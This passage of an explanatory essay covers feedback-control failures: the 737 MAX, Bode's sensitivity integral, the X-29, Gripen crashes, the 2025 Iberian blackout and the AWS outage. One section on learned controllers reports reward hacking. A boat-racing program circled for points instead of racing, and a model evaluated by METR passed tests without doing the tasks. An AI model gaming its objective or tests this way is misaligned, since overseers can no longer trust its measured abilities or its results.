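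The 737 MAX does not settle the question either, because Boeing never did an FMEA for an unwanted activation of MCAS. It had classed the effect as "major", and the rules require an FMEA or a fault tree only for the two more serious classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT thinks that an FMEA would have exposed the reliance on one sensor. So the accident shows what can happen when engineers skip the older methods, but it is little evidence of how well those methods work. The STPA table above also had the benefit of hindsight. Someone who did not know about the crash could have filled in the row on timing and missed the five-second reset. The method's own developers see this difficulty, and Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for newcomers who get stuck on the scenarios and for checking that none are missing.

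### The missing probabilities

STPA lists ways a system could cause harm but does not estimate how likely each one is. A manufacturer with a long list and a limited budget needs to know what to fix first, and aviation regulators set numerical limits on failures. According to KNKT, a "major" failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours and a "hazardous" one at most once in 10 million. A manufacturer cannot show that a design meets these limits with an analysis that contains no numbers.

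Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities suit things that fail at random, such as metal parts, but that software and people do not fail this way. A wrong requirement causes the wrong behavior every time its conditions arise. They also cite a lithium-ion battery whose manufacturer had predicted one case of venting in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. To set priorities, designers can at least start with the worst losses, because STPA ties every hazard to a loss. The Finnish research institute VTT lists ranking STPA's results as one of the extensions to the method.

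KNKT estimated that the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, or a million hours of use for the sensors that feed MCAS, with one sensor failure. That rate is ten times below the limit for a "major" failure and ten times above the limit for a "hazardous" one. The estimate is very rough because it comes from a single failure. The older 737s had 25 false stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, most of them from these sensors. The calculation that allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor was therefore arithmetically correct, but it used the wrong severity class. That class was based on an untested belief about pilots, and a better figure for the sensor would not have corrected it.

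Yet KNKT uses the same numbers to argue that the right class would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Sensor failures and pilots' reaction times are random enough to describe with probabilities, and Boeing could have measured the reaction times in a simulator with all the alarms sounding. It makes sense to use STPA to find the scenarios, and to use probabilities for those that depend on random failures, as long as nobody treats the resulting figure as the risk of the whole system, since it leaves out errors in the specification.

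### Controllers that learn their own rules

The engineers behind MCAS and the A320's braking logic wrote each condition themselves. For a learned controller, designers instead write an *objective*, a score for how well the controller is doing, and a training program tries variations in behaviour and keeps those that score higher. The program selects by score alone, so it favours high-scoring behaviour whether or not that behaviour achieves what the designers wanted.

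In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this problem in machines that learn, such as a draughts program that had come to beat its own programmer. If we cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, describe training a program to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program instead learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

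At Warsaw, the gap between the written condition and the intended one did no harm until rain, wind and an uneven touchdown coincided. A search doesn't need such a coincidence, because it favours any gap that raises the score. If the score depends on people's behaviour, one way to raise it may be to change the people. STPA is also harder to apply here, because an analyst can list everything a computer can do to two valves, but not everything a program can do when it can write and run its own code.

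When an AI model exploits a test's objective, its measured ability can depend heavily on how those exploits are scored. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task's test without doing the task as intended.

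This does not mean the model cheated 24 times as often as it worked honestly. METR has few tasks long enough to measure horizons above about 16 hours, so near the top of its range, reclassifying a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. METR did not consider the June figures robust. They still show that a test score can depend heavily on whether the testers have noticed how the model passed.

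## Delay, limits and instability in the feedback loop

A controller with an accurate sensor and a sound specification can still make an error grow if its corrections arrive late. The thermostat with a ten-minute delay eventually settled. For simple controllers, an exact formula gives the gain and delay at which a loop will no longer settle.

### A correction that arrives late

Suppose an autopilot keeps a boat on a straight line. Once a minute it moves the boat sideways to correct its error, but it works from a reading that is *d* minutes old. If *k* is the gain, then

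next error = present error − k × the error d steps ago.

With no delay, a gain of 1 is ideal, because a single correction removes the whole error. The table shows what happens with a delay of one minute, after a gust has pushed the boat 10 metres to the right of its line. Negative numbers are metres to the left.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
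| k = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| k = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| k = 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

At a gain of 1, the autopilot brings the boat exactly onto its line by minute 2. But its latest reading was taken at minute 1, when the boat was still 10 metres off, so it moves the boat another 10 metres to the left. Each correction matches the error in the reading, yet the boat swings from side to side forever. At a gain of 1.2, each swing is about a third larger than the one before.

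The error dies away only if k is more than 0 and less than

2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1))),

with the angle in radians. The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step and 0.618 with a delay of two. For longer delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the highest safe gain. The earlier thermostat, with its gain of 0.5, could cope with a sensor that was twenty minutes late, but with one that was thirty minutes late the swings would grow until the heater was off for part of each cycle.

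### The price of suppressing disturbances

Even when the loop is stable, delay makes some disturbances worse. Suppose a current pushes the boat alternately left and right. With a gain of 0.5 and a delay of one minute, the autopilot cuts the boat's swings to about a fifth of their original size if the current's cycle takes an hour, but doubles them if it takes six minutes. By the time a correction for the fast current arrives, the current has turned and is pushing the same way as the correction. Raising the gain to 0.8 cuts the slow swings to 13 per cent of their original size but makes the fast ones five times their original size.

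Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a theorem in 1945 that makes this trade-off exact. It concerns the *sensitivity*, S, which is the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller running, divided by its size without the controller. A sensitivity below 1 means that the controller helps, and one above 1 means that it does harm. For the thermostat and steady cold weather, S was 1/(1 + G), or one eleventh. For disturbances that come and go, S depends on their frequency, ω. If the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies (faster than 1/ω), then

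∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. An *unstable pole* describes a way in which the plant runs away if nobody controls it, and its real part is the rate at which it does so. A pole of 6 per second, for example, means that a small deviation doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. A stable plant has no unstable poles, so the integral of this logarithm over all frequencies is zero, and suppression and amplification cancel exactly, whichever controller is used. For an unstable plant the integral is positive with any controller, so amplification outweighs suppression, and the excess is larger the faster the plant diverges without control.

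Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it in another. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy give an example in *What's New is What's Old* from spacecraft, which turn by speeding up or slowing down a heavy wheel. The wheel is a stable plant. The paper compares controllers with different *bandwidths*, roughly the range of frequencies over which a controller responds strongly.

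| Bandwidth, relative to the standard design | Peak sensitivity | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 5.1 times | 61° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 2.5 times | 44° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 1.6 times | 26° |

The *gain margin* is how many times larger the gain could become before the loop turned unstable, and the *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The fastest controller counters slow friction in the wheel best, but it more than triples the effect of disturbances near its worst frequency. Ruth and colleagues conclude that a spacecraft may point most accurately when its controller's bandwidth is well below the highest that the usual margins would allow.

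### The X-29

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) complained that his field had taught Bode's integral badly. He had come across it only once as a student, in an optional reading. He proposed calling the quantity in the integral "dirt", since a designer who digs a ditch at one frequency has to leave a mound at another.

In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) argues that a designer cannot spread the dirt too thinly to notice, even though the frequencies go on forever. A thin layer needs a loop that responds very precisely over a wide range of frequencies, and no real machine does. Above some frequency, which he calls the *available bandwidth*, the structure bends, the actuators lag and the computer samples too slowly. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

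Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, because an aircraft is more efficient when it needs no downward force from its tail for balance. Below the speed of sound, the point where the lift acts moves forward, which made the aircraft highly unstable, with a pole as high as 6 per second. According to Stein, flying it by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick on a fingertip.

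He assumed that the controller should suppress disturbances well up to 3 radians per second (about one cycle every two seconds) and that the available bandwidth was 40. Spreading the amplification as evenly as possible between those two frequencies gives the lowest possible peak:

peak sensitivity = exp[(π × 6 + 3) / 40] = 1.73.

A stable aircraft with the same hardware would have a peak of only 1.08. American military standards required a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 45 degrees, but the best loop Stein could derive had a phase margin of 35 degrees. Several design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, though none of them could have met the standard. The X-29 flew under a special exemption and completed 374 flights without an accident.

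*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, by Grauer at NASA, repeats this analysis with detailed models of the X-29. For one flight condition, Grauer computed the integral at three stages of the controller's design and got 9.5872 each time, which matches the predicted value of π times that model's unstable pole. The phase margin was also close to Stein's, at 35 degrees in the fastest condition modelled.

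Stein's explanation for the available bandwidth did not hold up as well. He attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computer, but the airframe began to bend only at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. Grauer traces the limit to the actuators and the part of the control law that compensates for their lag. That compensation had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so the figure depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein thought it came from the hardware alone. Stein's formula was also too optimistic. With a pole of 5.1, it gives a peak of 1.6, while the detailed model gives 2.7.

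Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. It is only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its airframe starts to bend at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Estimates from the hardware alone were again too optimistic, while a curve fitted to the detailed models was too pessimistic, since the actual margins were acceptable. Bode's theorem is exact, but a designer who uses it for a quick estimate has to guess the available bandwidth. The estimate can therefore show that a requirement will be hard to meet, but it is not accurate enough to set the requirement.

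### Actuators at their limits

Bode's integral applies when the actuator can deliver whatever the controller commands. Real actuators *saturate*, meaning they reach a limit. A heater has a maximum output, and an aircraft's control surface can turn only so far.

With an unstable plant, saturation limits how large an error the controller can correct. Suppose an error doubles every second if left alone, and the actuator can remove at most 6 units each second. The controller brings an error of 5 down to 4, then 2, then 0. An error of 7 grows to 8, 10 and 14, even with the actuator at its limit. The loop is stable for errors below 6, but larger errors keep growing, and increasing the gain makes no difference.

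In Stein's account of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the reactor was stable at its normal output of 3,200 megawatts of heat, but at low power, more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but nothing in the hardware enforced this limit. While preparing for an electrical test, the operators let the power fall to 30 megawatts, then brought it back to 200 by withdrawing control rods until only six to eight were left in the core, though the rules required at least 30. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

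When the test began, steam built up and the power controller drove its rods in at full speed, but the power still rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rating. From the final surge, Stein estimates an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same as for a ten-foot broomstick, which most people can balance. The instability was mild compared with the X-29's, but the controller had too few rods left to insert, and they moved too slowly to contain it.

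This account is Stein's own simplification, based on a seminar held in the year of the accident. Later investigators put more weight on the design of the rods, whose graphite tips could at first strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. If so, the correction was slow and also acted in the wrong direction at first.

Saturation also causes trouble in stable plants when the controller uses integral action. For example, a heater that runs on integral action alone might add 2 percentage points of power each minute for every degree of error.

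1. Someone leaves a window open for half an hour, and the room stays 5 degrees too cold. The command rises by 10 points a minute from its usual 50 per cent.
2. After five minutes it reaches 100 per cent, the most the heater can give. The room is still cold, so the command goes on rising, and after half an hour it stands at 350 per cent.
3. The window closes, and the room warms up until it is 5 degrees too hot. The command now falls by 10 points a minute, but it has to fall by 250 points before the heater begins to turn down.

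The heater therefore runs at full power for 25 minutes in a room that is already too hot. Engineers call this *integrator wind-up*. It is a form of delay, and the longer the actuator has been at its limit, the longer the delay lasts.

### Rate limits and the pilot

A control surface also has a *rate limit*, the fastest it can turn. Suppose the limit is 60 degrees per second, and the command swings back and forth once every 1.5 seconds. If the command swings 5 degrees each way, it never changes faster than about 21 degrees per second, and the surface follows it closely. If it swings 20 degrees each way, it changes at up to 84 degrees per second, and the surface falls behind. When the command reverses, the surface hasn't caught up, so it keeps moving in the old direction until the two positions match. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains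 that a slightly larger command can take an actuator from almost no lag to severe lag.

The pilot's commands and the flight computer's pass through the same actuators. The aircraft is stable when the computer flies it with the stick released, and also when the pilot flies it gently. The boat's formula shows how the two together can become unstable. Suppose the pilot corrects 0.8 of each error, one step late. The errors shrink because that fraction is below the limit of 1. Then a gust or a hard turn requires large movements, the surfaces reach their rate limit, and the response comes another step late. This lowers the limit on the fraction to 0.618, so the same corrections make the errors grow. Larger errors lead to larger commands, which keep the surfaces at their rate limit. In many older aircraft, the pilot felt the stick stiffen when the surfaces reached their rate limit, but fly-by-wire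 aircraft connect the stick to the surfaces only electronically, so the pilot may feel nothing.

Engineers have long called this a pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses "aircraft-pilot coupling" instead, because the older name implies that the pilot is at fault, when most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design.

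Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed twice in this way. In February 1989 a prototype crashed while landing on one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The airframe was about half as unstable as the X-29's. Press reports said the hardware had worked and blamed the way the control laws behaved when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Stein later confirmed that investigators had attributed the crash to unstable oscillations while the actuators were saturated. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned the control laws.

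In the second crash, in August 1993, the pilot, Lars Rådeström, was flying a display over Stockholm at 154 knots and a height of about 280 metres, according to Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash*. According to the National Research Council, he rolled sharply out of a turn to accelerate past the crowd. The control surfaces reached their deflection limit and soon afterwards their rate limit, and the aircraft rolled further than he expected. He reversed the stick, which demanded maximum deflection at the maximum rate. The surfaces could then no longer carry out the computer's stabilizing commands either, and the delay between the stick and the aircraft's response in pitch grew from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The nose pitched up, and Rådeström ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

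After the pilot ejected, the aircraft appeared to return to stable flight before it hit the ground. Australian Aviation reports a belief that the accident would probably not have happened if he had let go of the stick or moved it more gently. That fits the idea that the computer could fly the aircraft alone, but letting go would be hard for a pilot whose aircraft is rolling the wrong way at 280 metres.

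### Margins, anti-wind-up and limits on authority

The main defence against instability is to leave a stability margin. A phase margin can be expressed as the extra delay a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. For the X-29, a phase margin of 35 degrees comes to about 43 milliseconds in the fastest condition that Grauer modelled. An ordinary margin allows for worn parts and an imperfect process model, but not for the roughly 700 milliseconds of delay that the Gripen's rate limit added. Engineers also usually calculate margins for small movements, in which no actuator saturates, so a loop with good calculated margins can lose them all in one large manoeuvre.

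Pilots also reduce the loop's stability margin. The National Research Council puts the gain margin of a pilot on a precise tracking task at about 1.5, so the loop would be on the edge of instability if either the pilot or the aircraft became 50 percent more responsive. The Council describes a test of a backup control system for the F-14 fighter that cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The testers knew the risk and approached a tanker aircraft in small steps. The F-14 handled well until it was about five feet from the refuelling basket, but it began to oscillate violently the moment its probe made contact. By the time the probe came free, the aircraft was higher than the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees.

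A later test showed why the careful earlier steps had revealed nothing. The pilot had been watching the tanker's fuselage to hold his position to within feet, then switched to watching the basket for the last moments, when he needed to be accurate to within inches. His stick movements tripled in size in the seconds before contact. His gain had risen sharply with the need for precision, so the earlier steps had tested a loop with much lower gain.

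In its simplest form, *anti-wind-up* stops the integrator from adding to the command while the actuator is at its limit, so that the command can fall as soon as the error reverses. In the heating example, this would prevent the 25 minutes of wasted heat. Boeing had to make a related change to how the 777's software managed an integrator. In July 1994, a test aircraft had pitched up and down repeatedly just after touchdown, partly because the integrator delayed the response whenever the pilot reversed a large movement of the control column.

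Anti-wind-up cannot make the actuator stronger or faster, so designers usually also limit *authority*, meaning how much a pilot or a controller may command. After the second crash, Saab added 11 filters to the Gripen's software. FlightGlobal reports that they limit the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approach their top speed, which removes the delay when the pilot quickly reverses direction. The first redesign had failed, but this one worked, and Saab had delivered 30 of the aircraft by 1996.

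With such a limit, the pilot cannot get the movement that the filter holds back, even in an emergency that calls for it. Limiting the stabilizing controller itself would be worse. In the example where errors double every second, cutting the actuator's authority from 6 units to 4 would also cut the largest recoverable error from 6 to 4. Designing the control laws for a lower available bandwidth makes rate limits less dangerous, but by Bode's integral it raises the peak sensitivity, especially for unstable aircraft.

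Designers can reduce the total itself only by building a less unstable plant. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and the X-29 fell a third short of that. Designers may accept a lower ratio in return for an aircraft that is lighter or turns faster. They then depend on having found every situation in which the actuators could saturate, which is hard to check. In 1992, an American YF-22 fighter hit the runway after four or five growing oscillations. Investigators had pilots try to reproduce the oscillations in a simulator, and none could.

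## Several controllers acting on one system

In the Gripen, the pilot and the flight computer needed the same control surfaces at the same moment. Many systems have far more than two controllers, and different people chose their set points. In such systems, when one controller corrects its own error, it disturbs the others.

Suppose a room has a heater set to 21 degrees and an air conditioner set to 20, both with integral action. At 20.5 degrees, the room is half a degree below the heater's setting and half a degree above the air conditioner's, so both keep increasing their output until one reaches its limit. If the air conditioner is weaker, it runs at full power indefinitely while the room stays at 21. Neither machine is faulty, and the only sign of a problem is an unusual electricity bill.

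Protective cut-outs can make a whole system fail, which is worse than wasting power. A cellar might be kept dry by five pumps, each of which removes 20 litres a minute and switches itself off if water gets too near its motor. If 110 litres a minute flow in, the cellar gains 10 litres a minute until the water reaches the lowest pump, which cuts out. The cellar then gains 30 litres a minute, and 50 once the second pump cuts out. Soon all five pumps have shut off to protect themselves, and the cellar fills at the full 110. A sixth pump would have prevented this, because six pumps can remove 120 litres a minute.

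On 28 April 2025 much the same thing happened to the electricity grid of Spain and Portugal, with voltage in place of water.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and equipment fails if the voltage goes far above that. Grid operators also control frequency, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and falls when generators supply less power than people use. Frequency is nearly the same across the continent, but voltage differs from place to place, so local plants and equipment have to control it.

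Because the current keeps reversing, some equipment takes in energy during one part of each cycle and returns it in the next, without the energy doing any work. Engineers call this exchange *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Active power, which lights lamps and turns motors, is measured in megawatts (MW). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. The power engineer Janusz Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

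A power line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If a line always produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 100 at full current (invented figures), it absorbs 40 more than it produces. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it supplies a net 35 Mvar to the system. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage.

Several kinds of device affected the voltage in Spain, and most of them were responding to something else.

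| Device | What it responds to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Large conventional generator | Voltage nearby | Continuously absorbs or produces reactive power |
| Wind or solar plant | Its own active power | Absorbs reactive power in fixed proportion |
| Shunt reactor, a large coil | An operator's decision | Absorbs reactive power while connected |
| Overvoltage protection | Voltage at one plant or transformer | Disconnects it |
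| Automatic load shedding | Frequency | Disconnects pumps and consumers |

### The half hour before the blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, published on 20 March 2026. According to Bialek, wind and solar plants were generating about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity at midday, mostly in the southwest. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage, few of them in the south.

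From 12:03, power and voltage across the peninsula swung about once every 1.6 seconds for five minutes. The panel traced this to converters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a single solar plant. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, of a kind engineers have long known about, with Iberia swinging against eastern Europe once every five seconds.

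The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure. They reconnected lines inside Spain, ten of them at 400 kV by Bialek's count, and cut exports to France, partly by turning down solar plants in the south. These measures damp oscillations, but they also reduce the current in each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV, well within Spanish limits.

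The panel judged the damping successful. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, is more critical. It estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and argues that operators treated the symptoms while the cause remained. It also notes more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage. Two of Spain's big generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and they have an interest in drawing attention to the control room. Still, both accounts are partly right, because the swings died away each time but then came back.

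### The cascade

From 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to run at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. If they absorbed 1 Mvar for every 5 MW (an assumed figure), the grid lost 100 Mvar of absorption as the voltage was rising. For voltage, this is open-loop control, because the plant does the same thing whether the voltage is high or low.

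Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, for reasons nobody has established. Local networks drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar panels switched themselves off as the voltage rose.

Conventional plants should have absorbed the excess. Their rule required them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, but the panel found that several large plants had not. The rule set no speed of response and imposed no financial penalty for missing the target. The remaining option was to connect more shunt reactors. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's press briefing, reports that about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to decide on each further connection and make it by hand, and they had little more than a minute.

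| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all out |
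| 12:33:23–24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

At the same assumed proportion, the first three events removed about 400 Mvar of absorption in 20 seconds. Each one also reduced the current on the lines out of the southwest, which raised the voltage further and set off the next one. The direct-current link was set to hold its power constant, so it kept exporting electricity to France until the end.

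When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission voltage was still below Spain's upper limit. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the limit in most of Europe is 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a plant could be allowed to disconnect while the grid was still within its limits. In Leveson's terms, nobody enforced the constraint that plants must withstand any voltage the grid may reach.

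Some plants disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection to trip below the required threshold, or without the delay that would have kept the plant connected through a brief spike. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, and that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the seconds after 12:33:16. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, the engineer Miguel de Simón Martín says some owners told the panel they keep no record of such events.

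More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding is a controller with a frequency target. When a large power station fails, the frequency falls, and the scheme disconnects consumers until demand matches the remaining supply. On 28 April the frequency fell because so many plants had gone offline, and the panel confirmed that the schemes in both countries worked as designed.

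But consumers' motors absorb reactive power, and disconnecting them also lightens the load on the lines. So the scheme raised the voltage every time it removed demand to support the frequency. According to Bialek, more plants then tripped and the frequency fell again. EPRI agrees that load shedding can make an overvoltage worse. Load shedding can also disconnect a district's solar panels along with its consumers, which removes supply from a grid already short of it.

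The overvoltage was also brief. According to an extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's incident scale counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no voltage violation before the blackout.

The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more *inertia* would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning, which slows any change in frequency. Solar panels have none, and many people first blamed the cascade on a lack of it. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank that supports the move to renewables, says the Spanish grid had recently run reliably with even less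 inertia. Heavier flywheels on the pumps in the cellar would have made no difference either.

### Remedies and responsibility

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that the panel made 23 recommendations. Most of those on voltage would close control loops that had been open. Wind and solar plants should respond to the voltage wherever possible, and reactors should switch automatically. Spain should keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV between the top of the range and the lowest voltage at which a plant may disconnect. Grid operators should check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, and defence plans should react to fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain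 had already changed its main rule in June 2025 so that renewable plants can help control voltage.

These remedies add many more controllers acting on the same voltage, and they could end up correcting one another. Converter controls already caused the first oscillation on 28 April. The transformers that feed local networks wait before acting and ignore small errors to avoid needless switching, but Bialek lists those delays among the reasons the response to the rising voltage was slow. The panel suggests that operators explore regulating voltage centrally or by zone, which would at least give the controllers a common target.

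The panel did not assign liability. Spain's government and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blame generating companies for failing to control voltage as required. The generators mostly blame planning. EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling plants scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody had replaced one that became unavailable the night before. The president of Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, has defended its conduct "before, during, and after the incident", according to Industrial News' *Europe’s grids need more resilience finds ENTSO-E’s April blackout investigation*.

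The regulator, the CNMC, can also be criticised for taking nearly five years to approve the rule that lets renewables control voltage. El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that Joan Groizard, the secretary of state for energy, defended the regulator in parliament by saying that companies with an economic interest in the matter had held the rule up. He also admitted there had been no great urgency, because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country.

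In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies. Three of the cases concern "very serious" breaches, and by December the CNMC had worked out the first proposed fines for minor ones, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC plans to leave Red Eléctrica's case until last. An open case does not show that a company caused the blackout. Blame will be hard to divide because the generators, the grid operator or a better rule could have provided a larger reserve of reactive power, and each party can fairly say that the others did not.

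The growing share of wind and solar power in Spain mattered because these plants had replaced generators that controlled voltage, and the rules did not require them to do the same. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said at the panel's press briefing that the problem was "not renewable energy, but voltage control". The evidence from Portugal supports this view. Portugal requires its renewable plants to help control voltage, and Bialek writes that it had no voltage trouble of its own until Spain's collapse brought down its grid.

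### The AWS outage

Software controllers can also undo one another's work. On the night of 19 October 2025, many internet services failed because programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database, in the Northern Virginia region. Programs reach the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numeric addresses of the machines to contact, but that night the record for DynamoDB was empty.

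AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes emptied the service's DNS record. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails. Two of them are called A and B here.

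1. A checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, then runs into unusually long delays as it works through its list of addresses.
2. The Planner writes many newer plans. B takes one of them and applies it everywhere within a short time.
3. B starts to delete plans much older than its own. Just then A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces B's new plan with its old one. A's check had been correct when A made it, but it was now out of date.
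4. B's clean-up deletes A's old plan, which is the one in force, and every address for the database disappears.

Deleting old plans and retrying delayed updates are both sensible rules, but together they left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had to restore the records by hand, which took until 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began. Having redundant Enactors protected against the loss of one copy, but this failure came from two copies working at once.

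A second conflict later that morning looks more like the Spanish cut-outs. An AWS system tests the company's load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, and takes unhealthy ones out of service. New servers were going into use before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the test, was removed, passed the next test and came back. This switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off the automatic failover. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. This account comes from AWS itself, but it is detailed and does not flatter the company.

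### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems make such accidents unavoidable. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. In such a system, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread, however careful everyone is. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare. Safety devices can make matters worse because they add interactions.

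Both outages fit the description well. Measures to reduce oscillation raised the voltage, load shedding raised it again, and the cascade took less than 90 seconds. Bialek is not pessimistic about renewables, but he thinks that grids full of converters have many "unknown unknowns".

The panel's findings suggest a different reading. The panel described its remedies as "already technically feasible", and Cortinas said that engineers had been able to control voltage this way for decades. The danger was not new either. EPRI describes persistent overvoltage in Spain in earlier years, and the panel found the causes so similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe that it began by amending the recommendations from that investigation. A month after the Iberian report, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia. Older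 evidence also counts against Perrow. Berkeley researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that had avoided disaster for long periods.

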